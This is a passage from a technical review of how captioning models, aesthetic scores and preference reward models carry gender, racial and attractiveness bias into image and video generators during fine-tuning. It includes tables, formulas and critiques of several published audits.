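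Captioning bias is easier to see when a picture doesn't make a person's gender clear. Of the models Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested, only LLaVA often mentioned gender unprompted. It described a man in 57% of its captions for faceless cleaners and a woman in none, although about 86% of US cleaners in that category are women.

They also compared Qwen2-VL before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. In the middle layers of the network, the vectors for pictures of faceless nurses and florists were closer to female words than to male ones. This association weakened towards the output in both versions, but more in the instruction-tuned one. The researchers conclude that pretraining created this weakening and that later tuning strengthened it. Because they compared versions of only one model and examined its internal vectors rather than its captions,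 the result is only a first indication of how fine-tuning affects descriptions of people.

Both studies show that current models still have gender biases, but neither compares a model's captions with its training data, so they don't show whether the models amplify biases in that data.

### When generated captions become training data

Bias in captioning models also matters for image generators, because developers now use these models to write much of the generators' training text. *i1* (2026), an open recipe for building an image generator, crops each training image to its centre before a vision-language model captions it. Its developers found that training on five captions per image worked better than training on one. Cropping first keeps the captions consistent with the image used in training. But it could also cut off a person's face, and the captioning model might then guess the person's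 gender, perhaps repeating the same guess in all five captions.

Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024), in *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, measured what happens when a captioning model learns from generated text. They used three methods that rely on large language models to produce more detailed captions for COCO's photographs. They then fine-tuned BLIP on each set and on the original captions:

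| Training captions | Average length in tokens | LIC of the training captions | LIC of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 17.4 | 14.3 |

The human captions are the baseline throughout, so their LIC is zero. Models trained on the two most detailed sets wrote much more stereotyped captions than the model trained on COCO's originals. The paper reports that training on generated captions amplified gender bias by an average of 30.9%, but this figure combines three measures, and the individual results vary widely. By LIC, the model trained on ShareGPT4V was less biased than its training captions. Training on the original captions led to the largest increase, 5.5 points. The models trained on FuseCap and ShareGPT4V were more biased mainly because their training captions were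 already more biased.

Length probably accounts for some of that bias. A caption of 166 tokens gives a classifier many more clues than one of 11, even if every detail is true. But 20.7% of the ShareGPT4V captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture, and 2.5% used the wrong gender. ShareGPT4V captions also mentioned handbags more reliably in pictures of men than in pictures of women, while COCO's annotators were almost equally reliable for both.

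Generated captions can also contain racial associations. Girrbach and colleagues found "assault/injury" among the topics most closely linked to Black men in a vision-language model's descriptions of people in LAION-400M. The photographs may explain some of this link, but a generator trained on such descriptions would learn it from the text as well as the images.

In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) connected an image generator and a captioning model in a loop. The generator drew an image from a prompt such as "a person feeling happy", the captioning model described it, and the generator drew a new image from the description. As the loop continued, the people in the images tended to look younger, and with emotion prompts more of them looked female. The drift could come from details the captions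 left out or from how the generator filled them in. Neither model was trained during the loop, so the experiment doesn't show how generated captions affect training.

Nobody seems to have measured that effect in an image generator. The evidence from BLIP suggests that a generator would learn stereotypes from the captions it is trained on, but the effect could be much larger or smaller, because a generator learns to produce images from text rather than to write text.

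LAION's web captions state the gender of female mechanics more often than that of male mechanics, which leaves few women among the images whose captions, like a neutral prompt, don't mention gender. This is one possible cause of amplification. An auditor can check whether generated captions have the same imbalance, without training a model, by counting how often a captioning model states gender for women and for men. To measure the full effect, researchers would have to train two generators on the same images, one with the original web captions and one with generated captions.

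## Checking aesthetic scores and reward models for bias

Bias can enter an image generator through its training captions, and also through the aesthetic scores and reward models that guide fine-tuning. An auditor can check a score or reward model before fine-tuning begins by using it to rate pictures of people who differ in gender or race and comparing the results.

### How choices become a score

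Most reward models learn from people who choose between images made from the same prompt. The model gives each image a number $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers image 1 to image 2 is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}.$$

Training minimises $-\log P$ for the choices people made, which pushes the chosen image's score up and the rejected image's score down. $P$ depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of being chosen, and a difference of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring image a 55% chance.

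Suppose raters compared pairs of pictures, one of a woman and one of a man, that were otherwise equally good, and picked the woman 55% of the time. A reward model that fitted these choices perfectly would add 0.2 to the score of every picture of a woman. A developer who used it to keep the higher-scoring picture from each pair would always keep the one of the woman. A slight preference among raters can therefore have a large effect on which images are kept.

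A reward model can be accurate and still be biased. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced PickScore, a reward model that predicted users' choices on new prompts with 70.5% accuracy. Human annotators scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8%, which is above 50% because the measure gives partial credit for ties. If the users' choices are biased, a model that reproduces the bias will be more accurate than one that doesn't.

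### Who rated the images, and on what instructions

The best-known scores differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| Score | Starting model | Who judged | Task | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP | Amateur photographers and AI enthusiasts | Rate an image from 1 to 10 | Ratings of 428,632 images |
| ImageReward | BLIP | Trained contractors | Rank 4–9 images by fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 136,892 pairs |
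| PickScore | CLIP | Users of a web app | Pick the better image for their own prompt | 583,747 pairs |
| HPS v2 | CLIP | 57 contractors | Rank images by aesthetic appeal, quality and fit to the prompt | 798,090 pairs |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | Choose by aesthetics, fit and coherence | 1.17 million pairs |

Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media, and their dataset doesn't record the users' age or gender. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) report that their annotation team had 32 women and 25 men, most of them under 35. They were instructed to consider "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". Only one person ranked each group of training images, so individual taste directly affected the data.

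The annotator instructions in *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) put less weight on taste. They define fidelity as being true to an object's shape and characteristics, so Spider-Man should have two legs. But the paper's own definition also includes "aesthetically pleasing".

For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had 9 to 19 people judge most pairs of images and trained only on pairs with very high agreement. This removes careless answers, but it can't remove a taste that nearly everyone shares. If nearly everyone picks the more attractive of two faces, those pairs stay in the training data, while pairs on which tastes differ drop out. Ma and colleagues also added 57,759 real photographs that an aesthetic predictor ranked in the top tenth of their category, so a bias in that predictor could carry over into the new reward model.

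The LAION predictor scores a picture without any prompt. Taylor and colleagues traced about 60% of its training images to an English-language photography contest site. Contest voters had judged how good a photograph was for a set theme, but their votes were used as general scores in training. Most of the other images were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, typically one rater per picture. LAION's founder said in a video that he had weighted the sources by his "subjective taste".

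### Scoring matched images

The largest audit of these scores is *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026). It covers PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2, plus two scores not trained on human preferences, CLIP similarity and VQAScore. VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the text describes.

They used three collections of matched pictures. CausalFace has plain faces that vary in race, gender, age and pose, while SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people in jobs and other settings. The researchers paired each picture with prompts such as "a photo of a nurse" or "a photo of a dishonest person". For every score, collection and prompt, they then fitted a regression,

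$$s = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{race} + \beta_2\,\text{gender} + \beta_3\,(\text{race}\times\text{gender}) + \text{error}.$$

The rescaled scores have a standard deviation of 1, so $\beta_2$ is the gap between women and men in standard deviations, and $\beta_3$ measures how that gap varies by race.

The gender gaps were largest for prompts that named a job. On average, these made up 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the widest gaps and 23.4 of the 30 with the strongest interaction between race and gender. The pattern was clearest for the plain faces. Men's faces generally scored higher for jobs that US labour statistics show are held mostly by men, and women's faces for jobs held mostly by women. However, men's faces also scored higher for a substantial number of majority-female jobs, while women's faces did not do the same for majority-male ones.

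Some of this would be expected of any score that measures how well an image fits a prompt. A plain face shows no uniform or workplace, so gender is one of the few clues to whether the person is a nurse. The gaps were smaller in SocialCounterfactuals, where clothes and backgrounds provide better clues. But a reward based on these scores could still bias a generator, because it would favour the usual gender for each job.

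A moderate gap in average scores is enough to change the gender balance of a dataset. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pictures of women and men, and the scores have the same spread in each group but average half a standard deviation lower for women. If a developer keeps the top-scoring 10% of all the pictures, about 29% of those kept will be of women.

For race, the researchers ranked the pictures in each matched set by score and averaged the ranks. HPS v2 and ImageReward ranked white people first and Asian people last, and white men above white women. This held for unfavourable prompts too, so white faces also ranked highest for "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people last. VQAScore ranked white people above Black people for favourable prompts and below them for unfavourable ones.

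HPS v2 and ImageReward generally favour white faces, which is closer to what Luo and colleagues called ignorance in generators, while VQAScore shows what they called discrimination. An auditor who used only favourable prompts could not tell the two patterns apart. Average ranks also hide the size of a gap, because a group that always scores slightly higher than the others gets the same rank as one that always scores much higher.

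### How well the pictures match

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the matched pictures also differ in earrings, facial hair and background. Such differences matter if they are systematic. For example, if the software that made a collection drew white faces with fewer flaws, or made them more conventionally attractive, those faces could score higher for that reason rather than because of race.

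Editing a single picture gives tighter control, but the edit itself can lower the score. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes an audit that altered pictures in graded steps. Scores fell whichever way the pixels moved from their original values. The paper attributes this to a preference for unaltered images, not for a demographic group. An auditor who only darkened skin would have seen the score drop and might have concluded that the scorer penalises dark skin.

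This doesn't refute the racial rankings, which came from comparing different pictures rather than editing one. Changing pixel colour also leaves hair and facial features unchanged, and a scorer may respond to those. But it does set a standard for tests based on edits, which should lighten and darken skin by the same amount, start from people of several skin tones, and check whether the two directions affect scores differently. The paper considers pixel edits valid for skin tone but not for body type, because changing the body also changes much else.

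### Raising the score by changing the noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested what happens when software actively pursues a high score. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts only the starting noise $\varepsilon$. If $G(\varepsilon, p)$ is the picture generated for prompt $p$, $R$ the reward and $K$ a term that keeps the noise realistic, each step is

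$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta\,\nabla\left[K(\varepsilon_t) + \lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t,p),p)\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A positive $\lambda$ raises the score and a negative one lowers it. The researchers ran 100 steps on three fast generators that make a picture in a single denoising step.

To see whether race changed, they needed starting noise that produced, say, an Asian woman from the neutral prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". The generators rarely drew such people unprompted. The researchers therefore made reference pictures with FLUX.1-dev for 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, and searched for noise that gave a similar result. From there, they let ReNO raise the score. On average, this share of the non-white people became white:

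| Score raised | Non-white people who became white |
|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

The great majority of people who started out white stayed white. Raising the ImageReward score also changed more than 39% of women into men, and raising the CLIP score changed more than 26%.

One objection is that the starting noise was unusual. The researchers had searched for it because the generators draw mostly white people for these prompts, so almost any disturbance might return a picture to that default. The best evidence against this explanation is a second run in which they lowered the score. Non-white people then mostly stayed non-white, and with HPS v2 and ImageReward some people of other races became Black. If disturbance alone were the cause, the results should not depend so much on whether the score was raised or lowered.

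The labels are a bigger weakness. The researchers assigned each picture to whichever of eight groups it most resembled, by comparing its CLIP vector with the average vector for each group's photographs in the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. According to the supplement to *Bias at the End of the Score*, they also tried labelling by skin tone but found it too sensitive to lighting. The CLIP method has no "unclear" option. HPS v2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP model, and raising a CLIP-based score could alter details that affect a CLIP-based label more than they affect what people see. The published examples show obvious changes in appearance, so this can't be the whole explanation, but having people label even a few hundred pictures would make the percentages much more reliable.

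The differences between scores may partly reflect ReNO's default settings, which multiply each reward by a different weight to allow for their different ranges. HPS v2 may therefore have moved the pictures further than CLIP did.

A separate test measured sexualised content using prompts that named a gender, such as "full body photo of a female person". Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as at least mildly sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin, measured as a fraction of the visible person, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of the rewards tested. With the generator PixArt-α, the flagged share rose by 25 points.

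These results show the direction in which each reward pushes a picture, but not how far fine-tuning would move a model, because the generators' weights never changed. A hundred steps on one picture push it hard, whereas fine-tuning usually includes a penalty for moving too far. However, fine-tuning also changes every later picture, including those for prompts not used in training.

### Attractive faces count as better pictures

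Raters may respond more to how attractive a face is than to race or gender. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". All of them then rated how attractive each face was, from 0 to 100.

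The key comparison used only the two real photographs in each set, so differences in generation quality could not explain the rankings. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image. This tendency was statistically significant whether they were told to judge fidelity ($p = 0.0018$) or aesthetic preference ($p = 0.0006$). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. A better design would collect the attractiveness ratings from other people.

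Asking for fidelity rather than aesthetics weakened the effect ($p = 0.028$, one-sided). The evidence is modest, since a two-sided test would give about 0.056, and the difference also looks small. Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard in which attractive AI-generated faces competed with less attractive real ones. The AI faces led by 131 rating points with the aesthetic wording and 117 with the fidelity wording, which on the usual scale for such ratings means winning about 68% and 66% of comparisons.

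To test reward models, the researchers used editing software to strengthen or weaken 40 features, one at a time, in 100 celebrity photographs. They scored the resulting 16,000 pictures with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely each score followed the strength of each edit:

| Score | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
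| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

MPS is another preference model, and HPSv2.1 is an update of HPS v2. For four of the five models, the correlation with attractiveness persisted with every type of caption. For ImageReward, it disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture. ImageReward's low scores for narrow eyes might be connected with its low ranking of Asian faces, although that label could also cover people who are squinting.

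The edits may have changed more than one feature. Software that learned "attractive" from labelled photographs of celebrities may also make a face younger or more feminine, and PickScore's next strongest correlation was with "young", at 0.56. In two sets of real photographs, which avoid editing errors, HPSv3's score had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in the score. This correlation is weaker than in the edited pictures, but it still matters because a person's attractiveness has no bearing on how good a photograph is.

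Mannering and colleagues also used ReNO to raise the HPSv2.1 reward for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With PixArt-α, average attractiveness, as predicted by software on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. The reward increased even though the pictures no longer matched the prompt. In a smaller run of 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and only 3 from female to male, and most faces that changed age group became younger. Fine-tuning two generators on HPSv2.1 and PickScore also produced younger and more female faces.

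This seems to contradict Abdel Magid and colleagues, who found images of women turning into images of men, but they used different rewards (ImageReward and CLIP) and prompts that named occupations. A reward model could favour women when the prompt asks only for a face and men when it asks for a pilot. Testing it only on portraits would miss the preference for men.

### Does the LAION predictor score women higher?

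Researchers often cite Taylor and colleagues' caption counts as evidence that the LAION predictor scores women higher than men. The counts compare the high-scoring pictures with the full set of about 1.2 billion, all of which had scored at least 4.5, using pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{P(\text{word and high score})}{P(\text{word})\,P(\text{high score})}.$$

A positive value means that a word appears in high-scoring captions more often than by chance. "Woman" and "women" had the highest value of any identity term in the audit and appeared in 15,706 of roughly 625,000 high-scoring captions.

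The predictor might favour women's faces, or it might favour the kind of picture in which women are common. High-scoring images came disproportionately from the websites of independent artists and photographers, who may photograph women more often or mention them more often in captions. Mannering and colleagues' edits provide some evidence on this question because they changed one face at a time. The predictor's score rose with blond hair (0.37) and earrings (0.34) and fell with a moustache (−0.31). The researchers saw no clear pattern in these results, but most of the features are more typical of women than of men in celebrity photographs, which supports the usual interpretation that the predictor favours women's faces. Scoring matched pictures of women and men would test this more directly.

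### Raters, images, prompts or CLIP?

The evidence suggests that the bias towards attractive faces comes from the human raters. People favoured attractive faces among real photographs, so flaws in generated images can't explain it. CLIP can't easily explain it either, because without preference training its score fell with heavy make-up (−0.33) and rose slightly with "male" (0.28), and attractiveness was not among its five strongest correlations. HPSv3, which isn't built on CLIP, still followed attractiveness most closely.

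The source of the racial bias is less clear. CLIP alone turned more than a third of non-white people white, so the starting model probably contributes. HPS v2 and ImageReward did so much more often, which suggests that the preference data adds to the effect. Abdel Magid and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found gender and racial preferences in the HPS and PickScore data. But raters could have produced this effect without caring about race. Xu and colleagues' annotators found distorted bodies in about 21% of images. If generators distort Black or Asian people more often because they were trained on fewer examples, raters who choose the less distorted picture will often choose a white person. The reward model may then learn to treat race as a sign of quality.

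Prompts could have a similar effect. Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that some sexual prompts and images remained in Pick-a-Pic despite their filters, and an audit cited by Abdel Magid and colleagues found child sexual abuse material in the dataset. Users who ask for sexual pictures will prefer the more revealing of two images, and a reward model trained on their choices may also favor revealing images for non-sexual prompts, such as a woman eating a pizza.

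ImageReward's weaker link with attractiveness doesn't prove that its instructions worked, since its raters, images and starting model also differ from those of the other scores. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change one of them at a time and measure the gap between groups again:

| Possible source | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Collect new choices on the same images, from other people or with other instructions | The gap changes with the raters or the wording |
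| Generated images | Collect choices on matched real photographs | The gap shrinks |
| Prompts | Leave out choices for prompts that ask for beauty or sexual content, and retrain | The gap shrinks |
| Starting model | Train CLIP, BLIP and Qwen2-VL on the same choices | The gap differs between them |

A useful control is to retrain on the same pairs with the winners picked at random. The retrained model learns nothing about preferences, so any consistent gap that remains must come from the starting model.

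Part of the last row already exists, because Xu and colleagues trained a CLIP version and a BLIP version of ImageReward on the same choices. They chose BLIP because it predicted preferences slightly more accurately (65.1% against 63.0%). Nobody seems to have scored matched faces with both versions. If only the CLIP version ranked Black people last, as CLIP itself does, that part of the bias would come from CLIP. If both versions ranked white people first and Asian people last by similar margins, the choice between CLIP and BLIP would matter little, and the next things to test would be the raters, images and prompts.

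## Following bias through the fine-tuning of a generator

A skewed reward model affects a generator only when a developer trains with it. The resulting change in a group's share of the generated images depends on the size of the reward model's preference and on how strongly the training keeps the generator close to its starting point. In an idealised form of preference tuning, this relation follows an exact formula.

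### How a reward changes a group's share

Suppose a generator draws women in a share $p$ of its pictures of lawyers, and a reward model gives every picture of a woman the score $r_w$ and every picture of a man the score $r_m$. Tuning changes the share to $q$. The developer wants a high average score but subtracts a penalty for leaving the base model, the generator as it was before tuning. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, multiplied by a strength $\beta$ that the developer chooses. Ideal tuning then maximises

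$$q\,r_w + (1-q)\,r_m - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right].$$

At the maximum, the slope with respect to $q$ is zero:

$$r_w - r_m - \beta\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right] = 0.$$

Rearranging gives the new odds of a woman:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\;e^{(r_w-r_m)/\beta}.$$

With 30% women, the odds are 0.429. If the reward gap is 0.5 against women and $\beta$ is 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds by $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$, and the share of women falls to about 13.6%. A weaker penalty makes the same gap do more damage:

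| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Women after tuning |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 1 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | 13.6% |
| 0.25 | 5.5% |

If the two scores are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the share stays at 30%, whatever the penalty.

Pictures within a group don't all get the same score, so the group's multiplier is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its pictures, and the highest-scoring ones count most. Two groups with the same average score can therefore have different multipliers, which an auditor who compares only average scores would miss. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 for women and 1 for men, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the share of women falls from 30% to about 17% even though both groups have the same average score.

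Some training methods also change the effective penalty during training. The one used for Qwen-Image divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group of pictures, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by that standard deviation. Early in training, when the pictures differ a lot in quality, the standard deviation might be 0.5. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a gap of 0.05 against women would then lower their share from 30% to 26%. Once nearly all the pictures are good, the standard deviation might be 0.1, and the same gap would lower their share from 30% to 13.6%. A small preference can therefore have a larger effect late in training, when it may be one of the main remaining differences between the pictures' scores.

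### When the penalty is weak or missing

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that without a penalty, the best strategy is to draw only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt. If pictures of women and men scored even slightly differently, every picture for that prompt would then end up showing the same gender. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces the problem to the goal of maximising average reward. The penalty only works against that goal and needs careful adjustment.

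When fine-tuning includes a penalty, the optimal model gives some probability to everything the base model could produce, according to a general result in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). This is a weak guarantee for a minority group, since a model that showed the group in one picture in ten thousand would satisfy it.

Developers also can't look up a safe penalty strength, because the best value can differ between models. Jena and colleagues can't compute the KL divergence of a diffusion model directly, so they use an upper bound based on the squared differences between the tuned and base models' noise predictions at each step. When they tuned with PickScore, SDXL made good pictures at a penalty strength of 10, while Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that value and did best at 0.1. Each value they tried needed its own training run of 32 GPU-hours.

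The penalty also applies equally to all sampling steps, although Jena and colleagues found that early steps determine the general kind of picture and later ones fill in details. If a person's gender takes shape early, a uniform penalty may preserve details such as skin texture better than the mix of people in the images.

Real training also usually stops well before the optimum. The formula is therefore more useful for working out which way a share should move, and what could make it move further, than for predicting the final percentage.

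### From human votes to generated videos

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender and ethnicity bias from human votes through reward models into a video generator. The reward models, which developers also use for images, scored single frames.

The votes came from HPDv2, the dataset behind HPS v2, and from Pick-a-Pic. The researchers looked for comparisons in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing. HPDv2 annotators favoured the pictures of men in 18 of the 26 activities with usable comparisons, while Pick-a-Pic users favoured the pictures of women in 11 of 18.

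These counts are weaker evidence than they look. If each activity were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would come up about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 almost half the time. The counts also give a tiny preference the same weight as a strong one. If any of the prompts named a gender, a vote for the picture matching that gender reflected accuracy rather than bias.

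The paper also reports a strong preference for white people, who make up 43% of one dataset and 40% of the other. Those shares could reflect whom the generators drew. To show a preference, the researchers would have to compare the share of white people in the chosen pictures with their share in the rejected ones.

The second stage used 100 FLUX images for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender. The reward models scored these against prompts that didn't specify gender, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". On average, HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations higher than women, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women higher by 0.10 and 0.12. CLIP, from which all three were fine-tuned, already scored women 0.07 higher, and neither HPSv2.1 nor PickScore differed significantly from it. So only HPSv2.0 shows a clear change in gender preference that could have come from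 the votes it was trained on.

The last stage was tuning. The researchers took a fast version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2 and trained a separate copy for 200 steps with each reward model. They then generated ten videos for each of 294 prompts that named an activity and an ethnicity but no gender. Three vision-language models labelled 16 frames per video, and the majority decided. The gender score is

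$$S = \frac{M-W}{M+W},$$

where $M$ and $W$ are the numbers of videos showing men and women. The share of men is $(1+S)/2$, so the base model's score of 0.80 means that 90% of its videos showed men. The table below also includes two reward models that the team built on purpose to prefer one gender:

| Reward used for tuning | Reward gap, men minus women | Men in the videos | Odds of a man multiplied by |
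|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 90% | |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 2.4 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 0.17 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 0.24 |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% | 5.1 |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | 0.21 |

The last two rows are the best evidence in the study. The team made 2.94 million pairs of FLUX pictures, with a man in one picture and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other. They trained one reward model with the man as the winner of every pair and another with the woman as the winner, and they also trained both on the same 537,660 pairs without faces. They then tuned one generator with each reward model, using the same starting point and training recipe. Only the labels on the pairs differed, so they must have caused nearly all of the 33-point difference in the share of men.

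### Why the size of the gap does not predict the result

All five rewards shifted the videos in the direction the formula predicts, but the sizes of the shifts don't match it. HPSv2.1 scored women higher by only 0.10 standard deviations, yet it shifted the videos further towards women than the reward built to favour women, which scored them higher by 0.74. With the same $\beta$ for both, the shift from HPSv2.1 should have been about seven times smaller in log-odds. The scores may have different raw scales, which would change the effective penalty, but there are other possible explanations.

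Cai and colleagues combined the reward with ordinary diffusion training on a set of web videos called WebVid-10M, and they describe no separate penalty for moving away from the base model, although the formula includes one. In the part of WebVid that shows the 42 activities and has gender labels, women slightly outnumber men, at about 55%, so some of the movement towards women could come from the videos. They can't be the whole explanation, because the copy tuned with HPSv2.0 was trained on the same videos and moved towards men. A control copy, trained for the same 200 steps with the reward switched off, would have measured the videos' effect.

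Another possibility is that the reward acts through a trait other than gender. Mannering and colleagues found that HPSv2.1 scores rise strongly with attractiveness. If training makes faces smoother and more conventionally pretty, the labelling models may label as women some figures they would previously have labelled as men. A test on matched pictures would show almost no gender gap because the women and men in them are about equally attractive, but tuning can change how attractive people look.

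T2V-Turbo is a public model derived from VideoCrafter-2 and tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other rewards, which judge whole videos. Men's share of its videos was 92%, compared with 88% for VideoCrafter-2. In the team's own experiment, the output had moved a long way towards women after tuning with HPSv2.1. The two extra rewards or differences in training could explain why the results differ. In the other public pair, ModelScope and a version tuned with HPSv2.0, men's share went from 74% to 76%, a change that could easily be due to chance. An auditor therefore can't infer which way a model's output moved just from knowing which reward the developer used.

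### Would a neutral reward make the skew worse?

Cai and colleagues chose not to build a gender-neutral reward model. They argue that on a generator that favours men so strongly, it would "merely reinforce existing imbalances". In the formula, equal rewards leave a share of 90% men at 90%, which preserves the imbalance without increasing it.

Their own results also count against the claim. By their measure, HPSv2.1 was nearly neutral, yet the generator tuned with it drew far fewer men than before.

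Tuning could increase the share of men in a generator's pictures even if the reward model gives equally good pictures of men and women the same score. A generator that has learned mostly from pictures of men may draw men better, and its pictures of men would then earn higher scores for their quality. To test for this, an auditor would score pictures from the generator that is about to be tuned, as well as matched pictures made by another model.

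### Bias that stays put from frame to frame

A person in a generated video can seem to change gender or ethnicity between frames. The researchers measured consistency as the share of frames whose label matches the majority label for the video. The share of videos with the same gender label in all 16 frames rose from 88.5% before tuning to 94–98% afterwards, and the share with the same ethnicity label throughout rose from 57% to 71–83%.

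The paper concludes that tuning makes stereotyped portrayals more persistent, because the same man now stays on screen throughout. This fits the copy tuned with HPSv2.0, which generated more men and kept their gender steadiest. But the copy tuned with HPSv2.1 also became steadier while its gender skew shrank, so steadiness isn't in itself a form of bias. Some of the steadiness may also come from the labelling, since sharper faces are easier to label the same way 16 times.

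### Recalculating the shares of white people

The study's ethnicity results need correcting before use. They come from the 42 prompts that named neither gender nor ethnicity. For each of the seven groups, the paper reports a deviation, which is the group's share minus one seventh. By this measure, the overrepresentation of white people fell from 0.64 before tuning to 0.37 with HPSv2.0 and 0.43 with HPSv2.1, which looks like a large improvement.

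The published numbers can't have been calculated that way. Black people have a deviation of −0.238 in the base model, and adding one seventh would give them a share of −9.5%. The deviations in each row do add up to zero if the baseline is one divided by the number of groups that appeared in that model's videos. Four groups appeared before tuning, so the baseline there was a quarter, but only two appeared after tuning with HPSv2.0, which made it a half. The rows therefore can't be compared with each other. Adding the right baseline back to each gives the actual shares:

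| Model | Published deviation for white people | Groups that appeared | Recalculated white share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.64 | 4 | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.37 | 2 | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.43 | 2 | 93% |
| PickScore | 0.68 | 5 | 88% |

These shares are recalculated and don't appear in the paper. They fit the study's design because each corresponds to a whole number of its 420 videos (374, 364, 390 and 371). A second table in the appendix, which counts the groups slightly differently, gives nearly the same shares.

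The apparent improvement disappears, because white people were about nine in ten both before and after tuning, and their share may have risen with HPSv2.1. The margin of error on each change is roughly four points, so chance could explain all three. However, the number of other groups did fall from three to one with both HPS rewards. The same correction applies to the public models, where the white share stayed at 89% in T2V-Turbo and went from 97% to 98% in the tuned version of ModelScope.

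The paper's text also cites −0.4352 as a large fall in Latino representation with HPSv2.1, but that figure is the change in the gender score for Latino people, from the neighbouring column of the table. Hardly any Latino people appeared in either version unless the prompt asked for them.

### Before-and-after tests on images

Mannering and colleagues found the shift towards younger and more female faces in a similar comparison on still images. They used PickScore to tune a small diffusion model that draws only celebrity-style faces, and generated 1,000 faces before and after tuning from the same starting noise. Faces that a classifier had labelled as non-white often became white. They also tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1. Predicted attractiveness rose over the three rounds of training. In the published examples, the people's apparent demographics changed and the images had fewer visual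 flaws.

The shift towards women matches the video study's results for the same two rewards. The two studies appear to differ on race, because PickScore left the white share of the videos almost unchanged. But the video model generated so few non-white people before fine-tuning that their share could not have fallen much.

Reusing the starting noise makes this kind of test more precise. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 pictures change from a man to a woman and 20 change the other way. The share of women rises by six points. If $b$ and $c$ are the two counts and $n$ is the number of pictures, the 95% margin of error on the change is about

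$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 1.9 points here. Two separate sets of 1,000 pictures, each with about half women, would have a margin of 4.4 points. The two counts are informative in themselves too. A share that stays the same could mean that no picture changed, or that 200 changed in each direction.

### When faces become more alike

Tuning can also reduce variety within a group. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, tuned FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2.1, using two common reinforcement learning methods. They then tested it on prompts that asked for many different people, art styles, layouts and kinds of lighting, with 800 prompts for each. Their identity score measures how alike the faces are, and their style score measures how many of the requested styles the model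 can still produce:

| Model | Likeness of faces (lower is more varied) | Style coverage (higher is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX before tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 |
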